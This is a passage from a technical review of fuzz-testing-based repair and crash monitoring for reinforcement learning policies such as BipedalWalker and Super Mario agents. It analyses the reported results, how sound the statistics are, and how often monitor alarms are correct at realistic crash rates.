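| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | 0.0% | −13.1% | +17.6% | −57.7% |
| Diffusion | +27.6% | +15.3% | −2.4% | −14.1% | +17.6% | +2.9% |
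| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −2.0% | −11.9% | −11.8% | −79.5% |
| Quality-diversity | +15.1% | +30.7% | −1.5% | −19.5% | +22.4% | −41.5% |

Kang and colleagues highlight that quality-diversity search found 41.5% fewer crashes in a policy after it was repaired with the search's own crashes. They attribute the reduction to the variety of those crashes. But four of the other five repairs reduced the search's crash count even more, so the result is weak evidence that its crashes are good training data. In the same repaired policy, random testing found 15.1% more crashes and MDPFuzz found 30.7% more.

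Retraining on CureFuzz's crashes had the worst side effect, increasing the number of crashes found by random testing from 4,399 to 6,502. CureFuzz itself found the same number as before, so a developer who tested only with CureFuzz would have missed the damage. Kang and colleagues suspect that very unusual crashes shift the training data too far from normal walking.

Only SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced the count for all six methods. The paper's text gives a range of 17.5% to 79.5% for the reductions, but the smallest reduction in its table is 2.0%.

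Kang and colleagues give no spread for these counts, so some of the changes may be due to chance. If each count comes from one run, the spreads in their main comparison put MDPFuzz's reduction after its own repair at roughly 1.7 times its standard error and SeqDivFuzz's drop from 85 to 75 crashes at roughly 1.2 times, so neither is certain. The changes measured by random testing are much larger than its normal variation. However, these spreads don't include variation from the fine-tuning, which might produce a different policy with another random seed.

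Before repair, quality-diversity search found 2,418 crashes in the original policy here but 7,330 in the main comparison, and the paper does not explain the difference.

### Fixed failures and new failures

Kang and colleagues also ran each repaired policy on the 1,000 random scenarios they had set aside at the start, 16 of which the original policy had failed. They report the failure rate after each repair and the share of regressions, which are failures that the repair introduced. If that share is of all 1,000 scenarios, we can calculate by subtraction how many of the original failures each repair fixed.

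| Crashes used for repair | Failures after repair | New failures | Old failures fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 26 | 20 | 10 |
| MDPFuzz | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| CureFuzz | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Diffusion | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Quality-diversity | 19 | 15 | 12 |

Every repair fixed most of the old failures but introduced about as many new ones. Even repairing with SeqDivFuzz's crashes, which gave the most consistent results against the six methods, left the failure rate at 1.6%.

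Part of this turnover may come from randomness in the simulator. If the simulator's random choices differed between the two tests, even an unchanged policy would fail in partly different scenarios the second time. Testing the original policy twice would show how large this effect is.

None of the changes in the failure rate clearly exceeds chance. The largest is the rise from 16 to 26 failures after the repair that used crashes found by random testing. If a repair were as likely to break a scenario as to fix one, a split at least as uneven as 20 broken to 10 fixed would occur about 10% of the time. The drops to 13 failures after the two best repairs are well within normal variation.

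The sample of 1,000 scenarios was too small to confirm a drop from 1.6% to 1.3%. To have an 80% chance of confirming it, a tester would need about 25,000 random scenarios for each policy. This would take about 40 minutes at the speed of random testing in this environment, far less than a twelve-hour fuzzing campaign.

### Training from discovered bug states

A developer can avoid labelling by letting the policy practise from situations it handled badly. Eniser, Lin and colleagues do this during the original training. They call a state a bug state if the policy earns less reward there than in a harder version of the same state. Before training, a fuzzer generates 500 or 1,000 pairs of easier and harder states. After every 2% of the training, they test the policy on these pairs and add any bug states to a collection. Some training episodes then start from a bug state, so the policy can discover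 better actions by trial and error.

The probability of starting from a bug state is

p = α(1 − Δ)

where Δ is the average change in reward from one episode to the next, after dividing all rewards by the highest one. The factor α was 0.5 in five of the six tasks. For three episodes with rewards of 100, 90 and 100, Δ is 0.1 and *p* is 45%. If the rewards fluctuate more, *p* falls and the policy spends more time on normal starts.

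In Lunar Lander and Highway, policies trained with this method had clearly fewer bug states than policies of similar reward from standard training. The method helped slightly in two grid games and had mixed results in BipedalWalker and a driving task at a junction. It produced high-reward policies somewhat less often than standard training did. Eniser, Lin and colleagues suggest that in difficult tasks, the policy quickly forgets how to act from normal starts after practising on bug states, going back and forth without improving. In tasks with few bug states, it may overfit to them.

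This experiment has the same weakness as the ACAS Xu repairs. The program counted bug states in the same pool of pairs that supplied the starting states for training, so the policy was tested on some of the states it had trained on. Another limitation is that the bugs were low rewards rather than crashes.

### Repair from demonstrations

Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, use a search program to find the better actions. It first finds one successful path through a level of Super Mario Bros., then uses a genetic algorithm to turn that path into many different successful runs, which serve as demonstrations. When the policy fails a test near a dangerous point, the program selects the parts of the demonstrations that pass close to that point.

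Fine-tuning mixes these parts with the policy's own recent runs. The share of demonstrations rises gradually from zero to one half to avoid a sudden change in the training data. The policy then trains for another 5,000 episodes in the game before testing starts again. For comparison, Tappler and colleagues gave the original policy 15,000 more episodes of ordinary training.

In level 3, the first repair removed almost all test failures, but rewards stayed low because Mario kept dying at a place the tests did not cover. Tappler and colleagues added demonstrations for that place, and the second repair raised rewards while keeping test failures rare. In level 4, the first repair fixed most failing tests but caused so many failures elsewhere that the policy became less safe overall. After the second repair, only one test still failed, in three of five runs. Extended ordinary training did not make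 the policy safer in either level.

They also repaired a policy that has to cross three rooms with lava. The paper reports that the share of failed tests fell from 0.16 to 0.0062, but its bar chart only goes up to 0.03. The starting value may therefore have been 0.016, which would make the reduction about 60% instead of 96%.

The comparison with extended training shows that the improvement did not come from extra training alone. Retesting after each repair revealed the new failures in level 4. However, the final tests used the same dangerous points as the repair.

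*RoboCoEvo* (2026) reduces the number of failures needed to repair robots that learn from demonstrations. It slightly changes recorded failure states in the simulator, much as a fuzzer mutates scenarios, and uses recovery programs to produce correct behaviour from each one. It then trains on equal shares of these corrections and the original demonstrations to limit forgetting.

### A monitor that reads neuron activations

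A monitor leaves the policy unchanged and raises an alarm when a crash seems likely, so that a human driver or an emergency brake can take over. Pang and colleagues built one from the policy's neuron activations. They clustered the activations from normal and crash-triggering runs. During operation, the monitor treats a state as abnormal if the activations it produces are too far from the normal clusters. Unlike MDPFuzz, the monitor needs access to the policy's neural network.

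They evaluated the monitor with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal state receives a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was above 0.78 for all five policies, though at 0.78 the monitor would still rank 22% of such pairs wrongly.

Even this result may be optimistic. The data set contained 6,000 activations, half of them abnormal, and a random 20% served as test data. If the data were split by state rather than by episode, almost identical states from one crash could appear in both the training and test data.

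### The last 25 steps before a fall

Kang and colleagues trained monitors for BipedalWalker that use only observations and actions. Each example was either the last 25 steps before a fall or a random 25-step stretch of a successful episode. They built a data set of 3,000 sequences for each of the six methods, with crashes making up 30%, and tested each monitor on crashes from all six.

Accuracy ranged from 93.2% to 100% and was at least 95% in 29 of the 36 combinations. The monitors usually raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of normal sequences, with a maximum of 5.16%. They worked well on crashes from methods they had not been trained on, which suggests that falls look similar regardless of how a fuzzer finds them.

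The choice of sequences makes the task much easier than real monitoring. BipedalWalker simulates 50 steps per second, so 25 steps cover half a second, and by then the robot may already be toppling. A monitor that needs all 25 steps detects the fall as it happens, too late to prevent it. The experiment does not show how well the monitors would work a second or two earlier.

Because crashes make up 30% of the test sequences, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 70% accurate. The monitor trained on crashes found by random testing reached 93.2% accuracy on sequences from CureFuzz, with false alarms in only 0.24% of normal sequences. Almost all its errors must therefore have been missed crashes, which amount to about 22% of the crashes in the test.

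Repeated examples may have helped some monitors. SeqDivFuzz found about 97 crashes per campaign in the main comparison, so even five campaigns would produce fewer than the 900 crash sequences required for a data set. Unless Kang and colleagues ran more campaigns, some crashes must appear several times, possibly in both the training and the test data.

A monitor that follows the whole episode better shows how early a warning can come. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) ran policies at random, labelled each episode as safe or unsafe, and trained a model to estimate the probability of a safety violation at every step. On three standard tasks, the model predicted violations about halfway through the episode with few false alarms. It relies on Q-values, so it only works with the same kinds of policy as STARLA.

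### How many alarms are correct

In operation, crashes are much rarer than 30%, which makes false alarms more important. Suppose that a policy crashes in a share *p* of episodes, and a monitor detects a share *d* of crashes and raises false alarms in a share *f* of safe episodes. The share of alarms that are correct is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The walking policy crashes in 1.6% of random scenarios, or 160 times in 10,000 episodes. A monitor that detects 95% of crashes and raises false alarms in 1% of the other episodes would detect 152 of these crashes and raise about 98 false alarms, so only 61% of its alarms would be correct. In a test set with 30% crashes, almost 98% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct.

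| Episodes that crash | False alarms in safe episodes | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | 98% |
| 1.6% | 1% | 61% |
| 1.6% | 5.16% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1% |

The example assumes one decision per episode, but a real monitor checks repeatedly. A 300-step episode contains twelve separate stretches of 25 steps. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 11% of safe episodes would have at least one, and only about 12% of alarms would be correct. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the system does after an alarm. Slowing down briefly does little harm, but emergency braking on a motorway can itself cause an accident.

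Fuzzing remains useful here because it supplies enough crashes to train a monitor for a reliable policy. The developer then has to correct the monitor's probabilities for the real crash rate. In training data with 30% crashes, the odds of a crash are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. In random scenarios they are 0.016/0.984, or about 0.016, which is about 26 times lower. A predicted probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, which become about 0.34 to 1 after dividing by 26, so the corrected probability is about 25%. This correction is valid only if the fuzzer's crashes resemble those that occur in normal use.
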